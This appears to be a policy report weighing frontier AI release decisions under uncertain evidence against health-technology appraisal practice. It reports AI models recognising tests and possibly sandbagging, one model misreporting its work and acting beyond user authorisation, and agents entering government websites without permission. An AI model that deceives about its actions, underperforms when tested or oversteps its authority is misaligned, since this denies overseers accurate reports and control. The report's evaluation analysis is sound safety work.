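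A positive result also has limits, because a model that passes a substitute task may not be able to do the dangerous one. Models did succeed on the virology questions, for example, but experts who took this as a guide to laboratory results expected too much. In a forecasting study that accompanied the Active Site trial, specialists and superforecasters predicted that 27 per cent of the AI group would complete the core tasks, about five times the actual figure.

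### Models that recognise tests

Testers can draw out a model's full ability only if the model tries. A model that recognises a test could deliberately do badly, which researchers call sandbagging, or it could use what it knows about tests to cheat. In tests of behaviour rather than ability, the model might act well only because it expects someone to be watching.

*EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i et al., 2026) measured how well 12 models can tell tests from real use. It used 413 transcripts from tests and 333 from real conversations and coding sessions. After reading each transcript, a model answered up to five questions, such as whether the exchange seemed to come from a real need or from someone assessing the model. The score is the chance that a model rates a randomly chosen test transcript as more test-like than a randomly chosen real one, so guessing would give 0.5 and perfect recognition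 1.

The scores ranged from 0.76 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Haiku 4.5 to 0.89 for Claude Opus 4.6. The newest model tested from each of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google did better than that company's older ones. The study doesn't cover the current leading models, but if the trend has continued, they are better at this.

Spotting a test when asked is easier than noticing one unprompted, so Li and colleagues treat their scores as an upper limit on what models would notice by themselves. That limit holds only if the models answer honestly. The scores also depend on which transcripts are used. All the models found conversations written by Claude more realistic than those written by other companies' models, and carelessly mixing conversations from different sources could change which model scored highest.

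Anthropic checked Mythos Preview's internal activity for signs that the model was considering whether it was in a test, including when it didn't say so. The summary *Evaluation Awareness* reports such signs in about 29 per cent of transcripts from Anthropic's main behavioural tests. Researchers who read only the model's written reasoning would have missed some of these cases.

None of this proves that models have been hiding dangerous abilities. A model can recognise a test without deliberately failing it, and Anthropic's monitoring of Mythos 5.1 found no sandbagging. But the monitoring could have missed it. Mythos 5.1 is among the best models Anthropic has tested at controlling what appears in its reasoning, and OpenAI's monitor caught few of the cases in which Astra underperformed because it was told to. Developers have good reason to believe that sandbagging is not yet common, but less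 reason to be confident that they would notice it.

Li and colleagues recommend publishing each test's results with a measure of how easily models can recognise it as a test. This would help readers decide how far to discount a low score. The measure matters less for a high score, because a model can't pretend to have an ability it lacks, although it can cheat.

### What outside testers can see

Testers from outside the company may have fewer ways to deal with these problems. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) defines three levels of access.

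| Level | What testers can do with the model | What the developer tells them | When it might be enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Send prompts and read the answers, sometimes with the model's reasoning | Very little | A minor update or a low-risk model |
| AL2 | Also see some of its internal workings, such as the probability it gives each possible word | A substantial amount | A significant jump in ability |
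| AL3 | Examine all its internal workings and retrain it | Comprehensive information | A major advance, or a release that depends on the results |

With AL1 access, testers may be unable to tell whether a model is incapable, unwilling or holding back. Reading the model's reasoning helps if it is honest. With AL3 access, testers can look for signs of suspicion in the model's internal activity, or train it on the task and see whether its performance suddenly improves. Knowing what the developer has already tried also lets testers spend their time on what it missed.

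The results of many dangerous capability evaluations are supposed to affect the release, so AL3 is the right level for them by the standard in the last row. Charnock and colleagues found that outside testers usually get much less access. Often they can only send prompts, and they have days rather than weeks to do it. The UK AI Security Institute and Apollo Research, which studies deceptive behaviour in AI models, had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5.

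External testers who have a week with a model may find a dangerous capability, but they can seldom rule one out. They can run the tests they already have, but they can't do much to design new ones for an unfamiliar model or find out whether a low score came from the model or from a fault in their software. If they find nothing, the accurate conclusion is that they found nothing in a week with the access they had. A developer that shortens this to "external testers found no dangerous capability" makes the result sound much stronger.

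Developers have legitimate reasons to limit access. Outsiders who can retrain a model can remove its safeguards, and a leak could help competitors or attackers. Charnock and colleagues think companies could manage most of these risks with secure facilities, temporary accounts and legal agreements, as other industries do. Giving outsiders more time to test would still conflict with the release schedule.

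### Checking tests against later events

Researchers could more easily settle their disagreement over how much to trust capability tests if they knew how well past scores had predicted what happened later. For the worst harms, they can't find out just by waiting. Righetti estimated that AI could raise the yearly chance of an epidemic started by one person or a very small group from 0.15 to 1.0 per cent. A year without such an epidemic is almost equally likely under either figure. It would take about 350 years without one before the evidence favoured the lower figure by 20 to one.

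Researchers can check benchmarks against more realistic tests. METR proposes large randomised trials at least every six months, so that developers can learn which benchmarks predict what people achieve in a laboratory and use those benchmarks for models released between trials. The Active Site trial cost $1.9 million, comparable to the cost of creating a leading biology benchmark, and METR considers a shortage of skilled staff a bigger obstacle than money. Four new leading models came out while the trial was running, so no company could have waited for such a study before every release. METR accepts that its plan suits only releases that a developer can restrict afterwards.

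Even a good series of trials wouldn't show how much laboratory success adds to the risk of actual harm. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* reports that forecasters expected the likelihood of a human-caused outbreak to only double if a repeat of the trial found a fivefold uplift. That estimate is plausible, since an attacker needs more than laboratory skill, but nobody can check it yet. The forecasts moved closer together after the forecasters saw the trial's results and one another's answers, but closer forecasts aren't necessarily more accurate.

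Evidence about how models behave arrives much sooner. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that limited, monitored use inside the company revealed unwanted behaviour that its pre-deployment tests had missed. Tests of ability should be easiest to check in cybersecurity, because defenders find and repair software flaws all the time. Before giving vetted defenders a new model, a developer could use its test scores to predict how many serious flaws they will find with it in six months, publish that prediction, and later publish the actual number. After several models, outsiders could see whether defenders had found more flaws with higher-scoring models, and how far off the predictions had been.

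## Releasing, restricting or waiting when the evidence is uncertain

A track record of that kind would take years to build, but developers have to decide about their current models now. When a test is inconclusive, the decision depends a lot on who has the burden of proof. The developer has to add protections or hold the model back if it must show that the model is safe, but the release goes ahead if worried staff or officials must show that the model is dangerous.

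Developers have differed on whether to treat a model as dangerous when the evidence is uncertain. In May 2025 Anthropic's policy required stronger protections for any model that had reached a threshold, and for any that the company had not yet found to be far enough below one, according to Anthropic's *Activating ASL3 protections*. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that OpenAI reasoned the same way in August, when it could not rule out Critical capability in Astra. By contrast, Reflection took a small, inconclusive trial as evidence that its Beam model gave novices no material help.

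Andrea Baronchelli, who studies complex systems at City St George's, University of London, thinks it odd that anyone debates the question. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to news that Open AI has halted roll out*, Baronchelli says nobody would ask whether a carmaker should sell a car whose brakes sometimes fail. The comparison works well for a known fault but less well for an ambiguous virology score, where the developer doesn't know whether there is a fault.

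The burden of proof also needn't be the same for every decision. A filter takes little away from users and the developer can switch it off later, so a reasonable suspicion of danger should be enough to switch it on. Cancelling a useful model deprives users of much more and calls for better evidence of danger. Making a model downloadable is permanent, so the developer should first have to produce strong evidence of safety.

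### What delay costs

Amodei has a personal reason to worry about delay, because his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. He believes AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years. If he is right, slowing the whole field by a year could lead to a great many preventable deaths.

A six-week delay to one model does far less harm, because researchers still have the previous model and the developer can give the new one to vetted laboratories early. People lose only the new model's advantage over the old one for those six weeks. But small delays add up if developers use each model to build the next.

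Some of the cost of waiting falls on the company alone. If customers switch from Anthropic to OpenAI for six weeks, Anthropic loses revenue but the customers still have a good model. NICE's calculations include costs to the health service but not a manufacturer's lost sales. An AI developer should at least list its own losses separately from those of its users.

Anthropic would reply that a careful company's losses can hurt everyone. In June it wrote that a worldwide slowdown would "likely be a good thing", but that rivals would race ahead if only one company stopped, according to TechCentral.ie's *Anthropic calls for pause of global AI development* (2026). Losing ground to less careful rivals is a real harm, but a company can cite it against any delay, so it should count for less than an identifiable loss, such as a hospital having to wait for a tool that finds flaws in its systems.

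### Middle options in health care

HTA committees often face unclear evidence, and they can do more than accept or refuse a treatment.

One option is managed access, in which the health system pays for a treatment temporarily while the company and hospitals collect more evidence. NICE considers it when a drug could plausibly be good value at the price on offer, but its committee is too unsure to recommend the drug for routine use. An agreement sets out what data to collect, who will collect them, what the NHS will pay and when the arrangement ends, usually within five years. NICE then appraises the drug again and may refuse it.

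Managed access makes sense only if the new data could change the decision. The committee that assessed lecanemab rejected temporary funding because it thought the new data wouldn't change its decision.

NICE can also recommend a treatment only in research, which means patients can get it only by joining a study. Far fewer people receive the treatment, but each of them adds to the evidence. This suits a treatment that may not work, or one whose effects would be hard to judge from ordinary hospital records.

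A committee can approve a treatment and plan to reassess it later. Germany's Federal Joint Committee, for example, can put an expiry date on its rating of a drug, and the company must then submit new evidence. The committee has to look again even if nobody complains, whereas a provisional decision with no expiry date can easily last for years.

AI developers could use all of these approaches. They could release a model to a limited group while they collect specified data, give it only to evaluators and researchers, or approve it for six months at a time. But a limited release provides useful evidence only if somebody plans how to collect it, as an expensive case in England shows.

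### The first Cancer Drugs Fund

In 2010 the UK government set up the Cancer Drugs Fund to pay for cancer drugs that the NHS in England did not routinely provide. NICE had rejected many of them as poor value. The fund began with £50 million that October and had £200 million a year from April 2011.

Patients got the drugs, but the government had not required evidence that would settle the doubts about each drug as a condition of funding it. In September 2015 the National Audit Office reported that the fund had approved treatment for more than 74,000 patients and spent £968 million by the end of March 2015. Its yearly cost had risen from £175 million in 2012–13 to £416 million in 2014–15, when its budget was £280 million. Yet the health department and NHS England did not have the data to tell whether patients had lived longer. Starting in 2012, hospitals had to submit records on cancer drug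 treatment, but many records omitted the patient's outcome.

In 2017 Aggarwal and colleagues put the fund's total cost at £1.27 billion. They found trial evidence of a statistically significant gain in survival for only 18 of the 47 drug uses the fund was paying for in January 2015, with a median gain of 3.1 months. Four drugs had accounted for most of the applications. They had 18 approved uses between them, and the fund later dropped 13 of these because the evidence of benefit was insufficient, although that evidence had not changed since it approved them.

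Some patients probably benefited, and a drug can help people even if it has no proven effect on survival. But the NHS should have learned much more than it did from five years of use in tens of thousands of patients.

The government and NHS England replaced the fund's rules in July 2016. NICE now appraises all new cancer drugs. If a drug looks promising but the evidence is uncertain, the fund can pay for it for a limited time, originally up to about two years, under an agreement on which data to collect. NICE then decides whether the NHS should fund the drug routinely or stop paying for it. The new fund had a fixed budget of £340 million a year, and companies had to repay any overspend, so they shared the cost of a long delay.

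An AI company that restricts a model for three months could repeat the original mistake. The restriction may prevent harm, but the company will learn little unless it has decided what to measure. It might count attempts at misuse that got past the filters, or unauthorised actions per thousand tasks, and say in advance which numbers would justify wider access. Developers can collect this data more easily than the NHS could, because they can log how people use models hosted on their own servers, subject to privacy terms, while the fund relied on busy hospital staff to fill in records.

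### Four decisions by AI developers

Anthropic and OpenAI have used several of the options between full release and abandonment, as these four decisions show.

| Model | Main evidence | Decision | Stated condition for changing it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4, May 2025 | Anthropic had not determined whether the model needed stronger protections against weapons misuse | Release with the stronger protections | Anthropic may remove or adjust them if it finds that the model is below the threshold |
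| Claude Mythos Preview, April 2026 | The model found and exploited unknown flaws in major operating systems and browsers | Access for a small number of partners, for defensive work | Better safeguards before general release of similar models |
| GPT-6.1 Astra, September 2026 | The model was less honest than its predecessor and went beyond what users had authorised | Cancellation | None for this model |
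| New Anthropic models, November 2026 | Filters against misuse fell short of what Anthropic wanted for more capable models | Pause on general release | Better filters |

Opus 4 is the clearest case of acting on an inconclusive test. Anthropic had found that its previous model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, did not need the stronger protections, but expected that a later model might. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) explains that the company therefore began building them early, and they were ready when Opus 4 was. They included real-time filters on requests and answers, and more than 100 security controls. One control limits how fast data can leave the company's systems, so a thief copying the very large files that make up a model would need more time and be easier to catch.

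These protections used moderately more computing power and sometimes blocked harmless requests. Those drawbacks were small compared with a possible catastrophe, so it was sensible not to wait for proof. Anthropic also said which finding would let it lift the protections. Stronger models soon followed, and by February 2026 Anthropic was relying on the protections to make its case regardless.

Anthropic knew that Mythos Preview was dangerous in the wrong hands, but not whether it could let defenders use the model widely without also helping attackers. It did not plan a general release of Mythos Preview, and wanted safeguards that could block the most dangerous outputs before it offered models of similar strength to everyone. By September it considered its filters good enough to offer Fable 5.1 to the public. Its condition for general release hadn't specified how well the safeguards had to work,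 so outsiders can't tell what standard the filters met.

### Why OpenAI cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI scrapped the release of GPT-6.1 Astra over safety concerns unrelated to the capability thresholds in its framework. The company had already released GPT-6 Astra despite that model's Critical rating, and had planned to launch the successor in October. Zeff (2026) reports in *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns* that the new model was better at writing and at finishing difficult tasks without help, but did not always tell users truthfully what it had and hadn't done. It also went ahead with tasks without asking permission, and sometimes used outside tools and services when this might be unsafe.

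OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, choosing to work on the safety of later models instead. *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026) reports that the company confirmed it would not release the model, though *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026) called the decision a delay. The week before, OpenAI had also paused training of its most advanced models after its agents entered government websites without authorisation. It said it would resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards."

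In *OpenAI won't release next Astra model over safety worries*, Kobie (2026) reports that Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, described a trade-off between keeping a model within its instructions and "avoiding laziness" when it meets an obstacle. An assistant that asks permission at every step isn't much use, so some overstepping is hard to avoid, but that doesn't excuse false reports about what the model did. A false report hides the overstepping from the user, who could otherwise stop it.

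OpenAI released the next version, GPT-6.2 Astra, on 17 November. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that it scored about the same as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but was more likely to leave out known obstacles when it reported on its work. It also showed more signs of recognising when it was being tested. Mowshowitz argues that OpenAI is losing ground because the scores are similar while the tests are becoming less reliable, which seems right.

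OpenAI cancelled one model partly for dishonest reporting, and seven weeks later released another that was somewhat worse in a related way than the model already on sale. The two decisions may be consistent, because GPT-6.1 Astra may have been much less honest than either of the others, and leaving out an obstacle is less serious than inventing a result. Outsiders would need scores for all three models on the same tests, and the score that OpenAI considers acceptable, to judge this or to assess the explanation that a model "didn't quite meet the bar". When OpenAI announced the cancellation, Baronchelli noted that the company had not released enough information to show how likely the model was to cause harm.

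One problem with a published bar is that developers could train a model to clear it. Fazl Barez, who leads an AI governance programme at Oxford, told the Science Media Centre that better results on the tests where a problem first appeared don't necessarily mean the underlying problem has gone. A sound condition for release would therefore include tests the developer had not used while fixing the model.

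### Anthropic's pause in November

Johnson quotes Amodei as saying that Anthropic paused new releases because its misuse classifiers, the filters that detect dangerous requests, "were not yet at the standard that we believe more capable models require." Anthropic had also held back full internal use of one advanced model while it tested the model further and strengthened its monitoring.

Separately from these steps, Anthropic postponed training its next model by at least six weeks. Lotz reports that the company wanted the time mainly to protect the model's weights and improve its alignment work, and that no incident had prompted the delay. Amodei said he could extend the delay if he was not satisfied with progress by January.

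A pause to improve filters has a good chance of ending for the right reason, because testers can measure how many hours skilled people need to get past the filters and how many harmless requests the filters block. Anthropic has said what must improve, which OpenAI did not do for GPT-6.1 Astra. Anthropic could also publish the number of hours it is aiming for. Without a published target, a company under commercial pressure can always decide that its filters have improved enough.

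Uncertainty about capability led to the decision in only one of these four cases, Opus 4. The other decisions depended on how well safeguards worked or how the model behaved. A developer that uses a delay only for more capability tests may therefore be collecting the wrong evidence.

### Staged release

A developer can also widen access in steps. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reported that a limited set of organisations would get GPT-6 Astra first, with paying ChatGPT users and software developers to follow "in the coming days". Semafor's *OpenAI begins phased rollout of GPT-6 Astra model* (2026) reported that the aim was to let businesses deal with weaknesses in their systems before everyone had the model.

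A head start of a few days helps a large software company that can find and repair a flaw quickly. It helps a hospital much less, because the hospital has to wait for a supplier's update and then install it on hundreds of machines. The preview of GPT-5.6 Sol lasted 13 days, which is still short for that work.

The other purpose of a staged release is to learn about the model before many people use it. A staged release is more likely to reveal common failures than rare ones. Suppose that 20 partners each give a model 1,000 tasks. If the model does something seriously harmful once in every 10,000 tasks, there is an 86 per cent chance of seeing at least one case. If it does so once in a million tasks, the chance is only 2 per cent. After a general release with 100 million tasks a week, the rarer failure would happen about 100 times a week.

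A small preview is also a poor test of misuse, because the developer has chosen partners it trusts. Twenty banks and software companies may use a model for a month without anyone trying to make a weapon, so an uneventful preview mostly shows that the model works acceptably for honest customers. To learn what attackers could do with the model, the developer has to pay people to behave like them during the preview.

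Managed access has an advantage in health care because the patients who receive a drug early resemble those who will receive it later. An AI developer can partly make up for lacking this advantage by using more stages. It could expand access from vetted partners to identified paying customers and then to the public, with a written condition for each expansion and a commitment to step back if the results get worse.

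### What further information is worth

Whether a developer should wait for better evidence depends on how that evidence is likely to change its decision. Decision theorists use the term "value of information" for how much better the developer would do on average if it had the information before choosing. If the losses from waiting would exceed that value, the developer should decide now.

In the hypothetical release discussed earlier, the model has a 2.4 per cent chance of being dangerous after passing one test. Releasing it with safeguards gains 1 unit if it is safe and loses 19.8 units if it is dangerous, so releasing it now is worth about 0.50 units on average.

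If the developer could learn for certain whether the model was safe, it would release a safe model and cancel a dangerous one. The model has a 97.6 per cent chance of being safe, so this is worth 0.98 units on average. That is 0.48 units more than deciding without certainty, so waiting for certainty is better if the delay loses less than 0.48 units.

The developer can convert this into a maximum waiting time. Suppose a better model will replace this one in six months, the benefits would arrive evenly until then, and the possible harm is the same whenever the release happens. Each month of delay then loses about 0.16 units of benefit, so the developer should be willing to wait almost three months for certainty.

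No real test is certain, but suppose the developer can run a second test as accurate as the first, which detected 80 per cent of dangerous models and cleared 90 per cent of safe ones. Of every 830 models that passed the first test, 810 are safe and 20 are dangerous. If the two tests err independently, the second will clear 729 of the safe models and 4 of the dangerous ones. Releasing only those models is worth 0.78 units on average. The second test is therefore worth 0.28 units, enough to justify a wait of almost two months.

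If the second test misses the same dangerous capabilities as the first, it will clear the same 20 dangerous models, and waiting for it gains nothing. A different kind of test, or a new group of testers, can therefore be much more useful than repeating the first test.

SecureBio, a research organisation that tests AI models for biological risks, gave OpenAI that kind of fresh look before the release of GPT-6.2 Astra. According to its *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026), SecureBio got access on 26 October, sent preliminary findings four days later, received updated versions on 6 November and delivered its final report on 13 November, four days before the launch.

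SecureBio tested whether the model would help someone get around the screening that DNA manufacturers use to catch dangerous orders. With the separate biological filters switched off, an early version rarely refused, although earlier models had refused at the same stage. OpenAI then supplied an updated version that refused every request on that test. The versions with full safeguards had refused throughout, so customers would probably not have noticed the fix. But without it, anyone who got past the filters would have reached a model that usually complied.

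The information was valuable because OpenAI received it in time to change the model. SecureBio worked while OpenAI was preparing the launch, so its evaluation may have caused little or no delay. A developer that had waited for the Active Site laboratory trial would have delayed its release far longer, for results about older models.

The same reasoning supports Anthropic's decision to release Opus 4 with stronger protections rather than wait for further tests. The protections were ready, and further tests could at best have shown that the model didn't need them. Waiting would then have spared Anthropic only the small burden of running them. Information that can't change a decision, or can change only a minor part of it, isn't worth a delay, even if it interests researchers.

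All of these figures depend on the starting estimate. If the developer had started from 20 per cent instead of 10, certainty would have been worth 0.95 units, because without it the developer would not have released the model. People who disagree about how dangerous a model is will therefore also disagree about how long to wait, even if they accept the same test results and arithmetic.

### Releases that nobody can reverse

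The calculation so far assumes that a dangerous model does all its harm once the developer releases it. If the model runs on the developer's servers, the developer may be able to notice the danger and withdraw the model before all the harm is done. If users can download the weights, the developer can't withdraw the model. Users can also remove the safeguards, so the loss in the example rises from 19.8 units back to the original 99.

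| Type of release | Loss if the model is dangerous | Average value of releasing now | Value of certainty first |
|---|---|---|---|
| On the developer's servers, withdrawn after a tenth of the harm | 1.98 | 0.93 | 0.05 |
| On the developer's servers, withdrawn too late to prevent any harm | 19.8 | 0.50 | 0.48 |
| Downloadable, without working safeguards | 99 | −1.41 | 0.98 |

If the developer can withdraw the model in time, it has little reason to wait, because it can release the model, watch it closely and get most of the benefit of knowing for certain. Releasing downloadable weights now, however, would lose 1.41 units on average, so the developer should hold them back. Finding out for certain would then be worth almost the whole value of the release. To break even without more evidence, a downloadable release would have to bring almost two and a half times the benefit of a release on the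 developer's servers.

Publishing the weights might bring more benefit, since people can run downloadable models privately, adapt them and study how they work. The loss could also be much smaller than 99 if an equally capable model is already free to download, because attackers would gain little from another. But published weights can't be recalled, so whenever the evidence is unclear, a developer has good reason to offer access through its own servers first. It can still publish the weights six months later, when it knows more.

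Some harms are irreversible even when the developer hosts the model. A developer can cut off a customer who is sending thousands of phishing messages and prevent most of the damage, but it can't recall a stolen database or a virus that somebody has already made with the model's help. The developer may also be slow to notice, as OpenAI was with the Hugging Face break-in. For biological weapons in particular, the middle row of the table is a more realistic guide than the top one, even if the model never leaves the company's servers.

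A company that keeps a model in-house while it gathers more evidence can still have the weights stolen, which has the same effect as publishing them. Its security therefore has to be good enough before it trains the model. Anthropic chose the right stage to delay when it put off training to protect the weights.

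## Conflicts of interest among those who test and decide

The estimates behind a decision to release or wait come mostly from people whose employer gains from a release. Some people think this is acceptable if the methods are good. They argue that a developer that chooses its tests in advance and publishes the results has little room to cheat, and that its staff know the model better than anyone else. Others think that even good methods leave too many choices open, so a company that wants to release a model shouldn't also judge the evidence about it.

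Conflicts of interest can distort an evaluation even when everyone involved is honest. An engineer who owns shares in the company may believe a reassuring result more readily than a worrying one, and may stop looking for mistakes sooner when the result is reassuring.

### How health bodies handle interests

NICE allows committee members to have some outside interests, because the doctors who know most about a disease have often worked with the companies that make treatments for it. Members must declare payments, shares and other financial interests, including those from the past year and those of close family. They must also declare non-financial interests, such as having publicly taken sides on a treatment. Depending on the interest, NICE lets the member take part fully, lets them answer questions but not join the decision, or excludes them. A member who was recently paid by a drug's maker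 for advice on that drug would normally have to leave.

Doctors and patients who give evidence may have ties to the company, but they take no part in the decision. The company's representatives leave before the committee decides.

A public research funder pays the outside group that critiques the company's evidence, and the company doesn't choose the group. NICE charges companies more than £100,000 for a standard appraisal, but the fee is the same whether or not it recommends the product.

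Panels that write medical guidelines often follow similar rules. Under the Guidelines International Network's 2015 principles, nobody with a direct financial conflict should help decide the direction or strength of a recommendation. An expert with a conflict may still join the discussion so that the panel can use their knowledge.

### What sponsorship does to results

The strongest evidence that good methods aren't enough comes from a 2017 review by Lundh and colleagues for Cochrane, an international network that reviews medical evidence. The review covered 75 papers that compared manufacturer-sponsored drug and device studies with studies that had other funding.

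| Finding | Likelihood in sponsored studies, relative to others | 95 per cent interval |
|---|---|---|
| Favourable results on effectiveness | 1.27 | 1.19 to 1.37 |
| Favourable conclusions | 1.34 | 1.19 to 1.51 |
| Favourable results on harms | 1.37 | 0.64 to 2.93 |
| Conclusions that agree with the study's own results | 0.83 | 0.70 to 0.98 |

If 50 out of 100 independent studies favoured a product, about 64 out of 100 sponsored studies would. The result on harms is too uncertain to show whether sponsorship makes a difference.

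The sponsored studies were no worse by the usual measures of quality, and somewhat better at keeping patients and doctors from knowing who got which treatment. The difference in results probably comes from choices those measures miss, such as comparing a new drug with a weak alternative or leaving a disappointing study unpublished. Companies may also be good at picking drugs that work, which would explain some of the difference without any bias.

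AI developers make the same kinds of choices. Reflection, for example, tested its Beam model without a comparison group that had no AI, and even perfect grading would not have made up for the missing group. But the bias in AI testing can run in either direction. A developer may want a low hacking score because a high one can lead to expensive protections, or a high score because it advertises a powerful model.

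There is less evidence about people who judge studies than about those who pay for them. In 2020 Nejstgaard and colleagues found that guidelines were 1.26 times as likely to favour a product if their authors had financial conflicts, but the confidence interval ran from 0.93 to 1.69, so this could be chance. In 2014 Pham-Kanter studied votes by outside advisers to the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA). Advisers with financial ties only to the company that made the drug had about 1.5 times the odds of voting in its favour, while those who also had ties to its competitors showed no such bias. An AI evaluator that works with several developers may therefore be less likely to favour one of them, though it could still favour the industry as a whole.

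### The approval of aducanumab

In 2019 the drug company Biogen stopped two trials of aducanumab, an Alzheimer's drug that removes amyloid from the brain, because early results suggested that the trials would fail. After more data showed a small benefit at a high dose in one trial and no benefit in the other, Biogen applied for approval.

In November 2020 the FDA asked its advisers whether it was reasonable to treat the positive trial as the main evidence that the drug worked. Ten of the 11 voting members said no and the other was uncertain. The FDA approved the drug anyway in June 2021. It used a faster route that accepts a change in the body, in this case the fall in amyloid, if it is reasonably likely to predict a benefit to patients. FDA staff had told the advisers that they were not using amyloid in this way, so the advisers never voted on the argument the agency relied on, and three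 of them resigned after the approval.

Two committees of the US House of Representatives reported on the approval in December 2022. They found that the FDA and Biogen had held at least 115 meetings, calls and substantial email discussions in the year from July 2019, and that the FDA had not properly recorded all their contacts. The two had also written a joint briefing document for the advisers. The committees called the process "rife with irregularities". The FDA replied that its own review had found the contacts appropriate.

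Biogen ran the trials, FDA staff reviewed them, outsiders advised and the agency decided. FDA staff are also not allowed to own shares in drug companies. Despite these formal safeguards, the reviewers worked so closely with Biogen that the advisers did not get a fully independent account of the evidence, and the agency was free to ignore their advice.

Separate institutions did more to limit the effect. The European Medicines Agency's expert committee recommended refusing the drug in December 2021. The following April, Medicare, the US public insurer for older people, limited coverage to patients in clinical trials. Biogen discontinued the drug in 2024.

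### Who does what at an AI company

The table compares the appraisal of a drug in England with a decision at two AI developers.

| Role | Drug appraisal by NICE | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Designs the tests | The drug's maker | Staff, with some outside advice | Staff, with some outside advice |
| Runs the tests | The maker, through hospitals | Staff and some outside testers | Staff and some outside testers |
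| Interprets the results | The maker, then an outside group | The Safety Advisory Group, made up of company leaders | Staff who draft the Risk Report, sometimes followed by an outside reviewer |
| Advises | Doctors, patients and the NHS | The Safety Advisory Group | Colleagues and sometimes outsiders |
| Decides | An independent committee | The chief executive or someone they choose | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer |

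The maker designs and runs most of the tests in both fields. The main difference is that at NICE, the people who interpret the results and make the decision don't work for the maker, while at the AI companies nearly all of them do.

It is therefore important that somebody inside the company can challenge its leaders. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) at the research organisation SaferAI checked what 12 companies promise about this. They scored each company's safety framework on 65 criteria taken from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Overall scores ranged from 8 per cent for Cohere to 34 per cent for Anthropic, with a median of 18 per cent.

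Seven of the 12 companies scored 10 per cent or less on whether anyone has the job of challenging management. The top score was 50 per cent, shared by OpenAI, the chipmaker Nvidia and G42, an AI company in the United Arab Emirates. OpenAI got credit for its Safety Advisory Group but lost marks because its leaders can decide without it. Anthropic scored 25 per cent because it asks for criticism but had no standing group to provide it. Seven companies, including OpenAI and Meta, scored zero on internal audit. All 12 scored zero on promising not to interfere with what outside evaluators publish.

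A company that adopted the best promise any of the 12 companies made on each criterion would score 54 per cent overall and 75 per cent on governance. The governance gap should be the easiest to close, since banks and nuclear plants have had risk committees and auditors for decades.

However, these scores rate written promises. A company may ignore its impressive document, or have tough internal critics despite a thin one. Stelling and colleagues suggest that companies without the most advanced models may find it easier to promise a lot because they face less pressure to act on it. Anthropic's scores also appear to describe its policy before the February 2026 rewrite.

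### Choosing an outside reviewer

Anthropic now has written criteria for the outsiders who review its Risk Reports. Reviewers must know how tests of dangerous abilities can mislead, and have reasons to be candid. The reviewing organisation can't have a financial interest in Anthropic, and neither can the individual reviewers or anyone above them there. These individuals also can't be relatives, partners or housemates of anyone at Anthropic. The company must consult its board on the choice of reviewer and get the approval of the Long-Term Benefit Trust.

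The rule on relationships is strict, and the executives can't choose a reviewer without the Trust's approval. The rule on income is weaker because it only discourages choosing a team that relies entirely on AI developers for its income and standing. A team that got half its income from AI developers would pass. The criteria also don't mention reviewers who used to work at Anthropic or hope to work there.

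*Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) argues that the evaluators' own standard, AEF-1, has similar gaps. The AI Evaluator Forum, an association of testing organisations, wrote the standard. Bak-Coleman objects that its employment check misses recent jobs, past consulting and pending job offers, that it is lenient about friends and family, and that donors can have undisclosed stakes in AI companies. The standard also can't stop an evaluator from softening a report in the hope that the company will invite it back. This last problem is the hardest to solve with a disclosure form, because every evaluator without a legal right of access worries about being invited back.

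Disclosure at least lets readers see how much money is involved. Transluce's *Independence and Transparency Policy* follows the standard, and reports that the nonprofit evaluator got 32 per cent of its 2025 revenue from the personal holdings of Anthropic employees and 6 per cent from those of OpenAI employees. Transluce took no money from the companies themselves and had done no paid evaluations. It holds no equity in AI developers and bars staff from evaluating a company in which they or their spouses have a significant financial interest.

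The donations were unrestricted, and the donors may well have wanted tougher scrutiny of their employers. But a third of a year's revenue is a lot to lose, and that money depends on the value of a company Transluce may evaluate. NICE's outside groups don't face that difficulty.

### Evaluators inside Anthropic

In the autumn of 2026 Anthropic began placing outside evaluators within the company. It announced a partnership with the consulting firm Accenture on 18 September, and on 15 October it said in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had started giving METR staff access similar to an employee's. Six METR staff got company equipment and workspace, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Johnson reported that Anthropic had also embedded SecureBio by the end of November.

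This kind of access should help testers who would otherwise get only a week with a finished model. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) explains that embedded evaluators can watch a model develop during training, follow the decisions about it and talk to the people who make them. Anthropic admits that there are no standards yet for what these evaluators should see or how they should report it.

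Anthropic pays Accenture as an independent evaluator, and said when it announced the deal that pooled or government funding would be better (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*). Accenture is large enough to survive without Anthropic's money. But it also earns fees by helping businesses adopt AI, and the two companies had already announced a partnership in December 2025 to bring Claude to large businesses. A critical report could hurt Accenture's sales.

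METR relies on donations and raised about $71 million in commitments in the six months to August. It took no payment from Anthropic for its work there between August and October, though it accepted free use of the models, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

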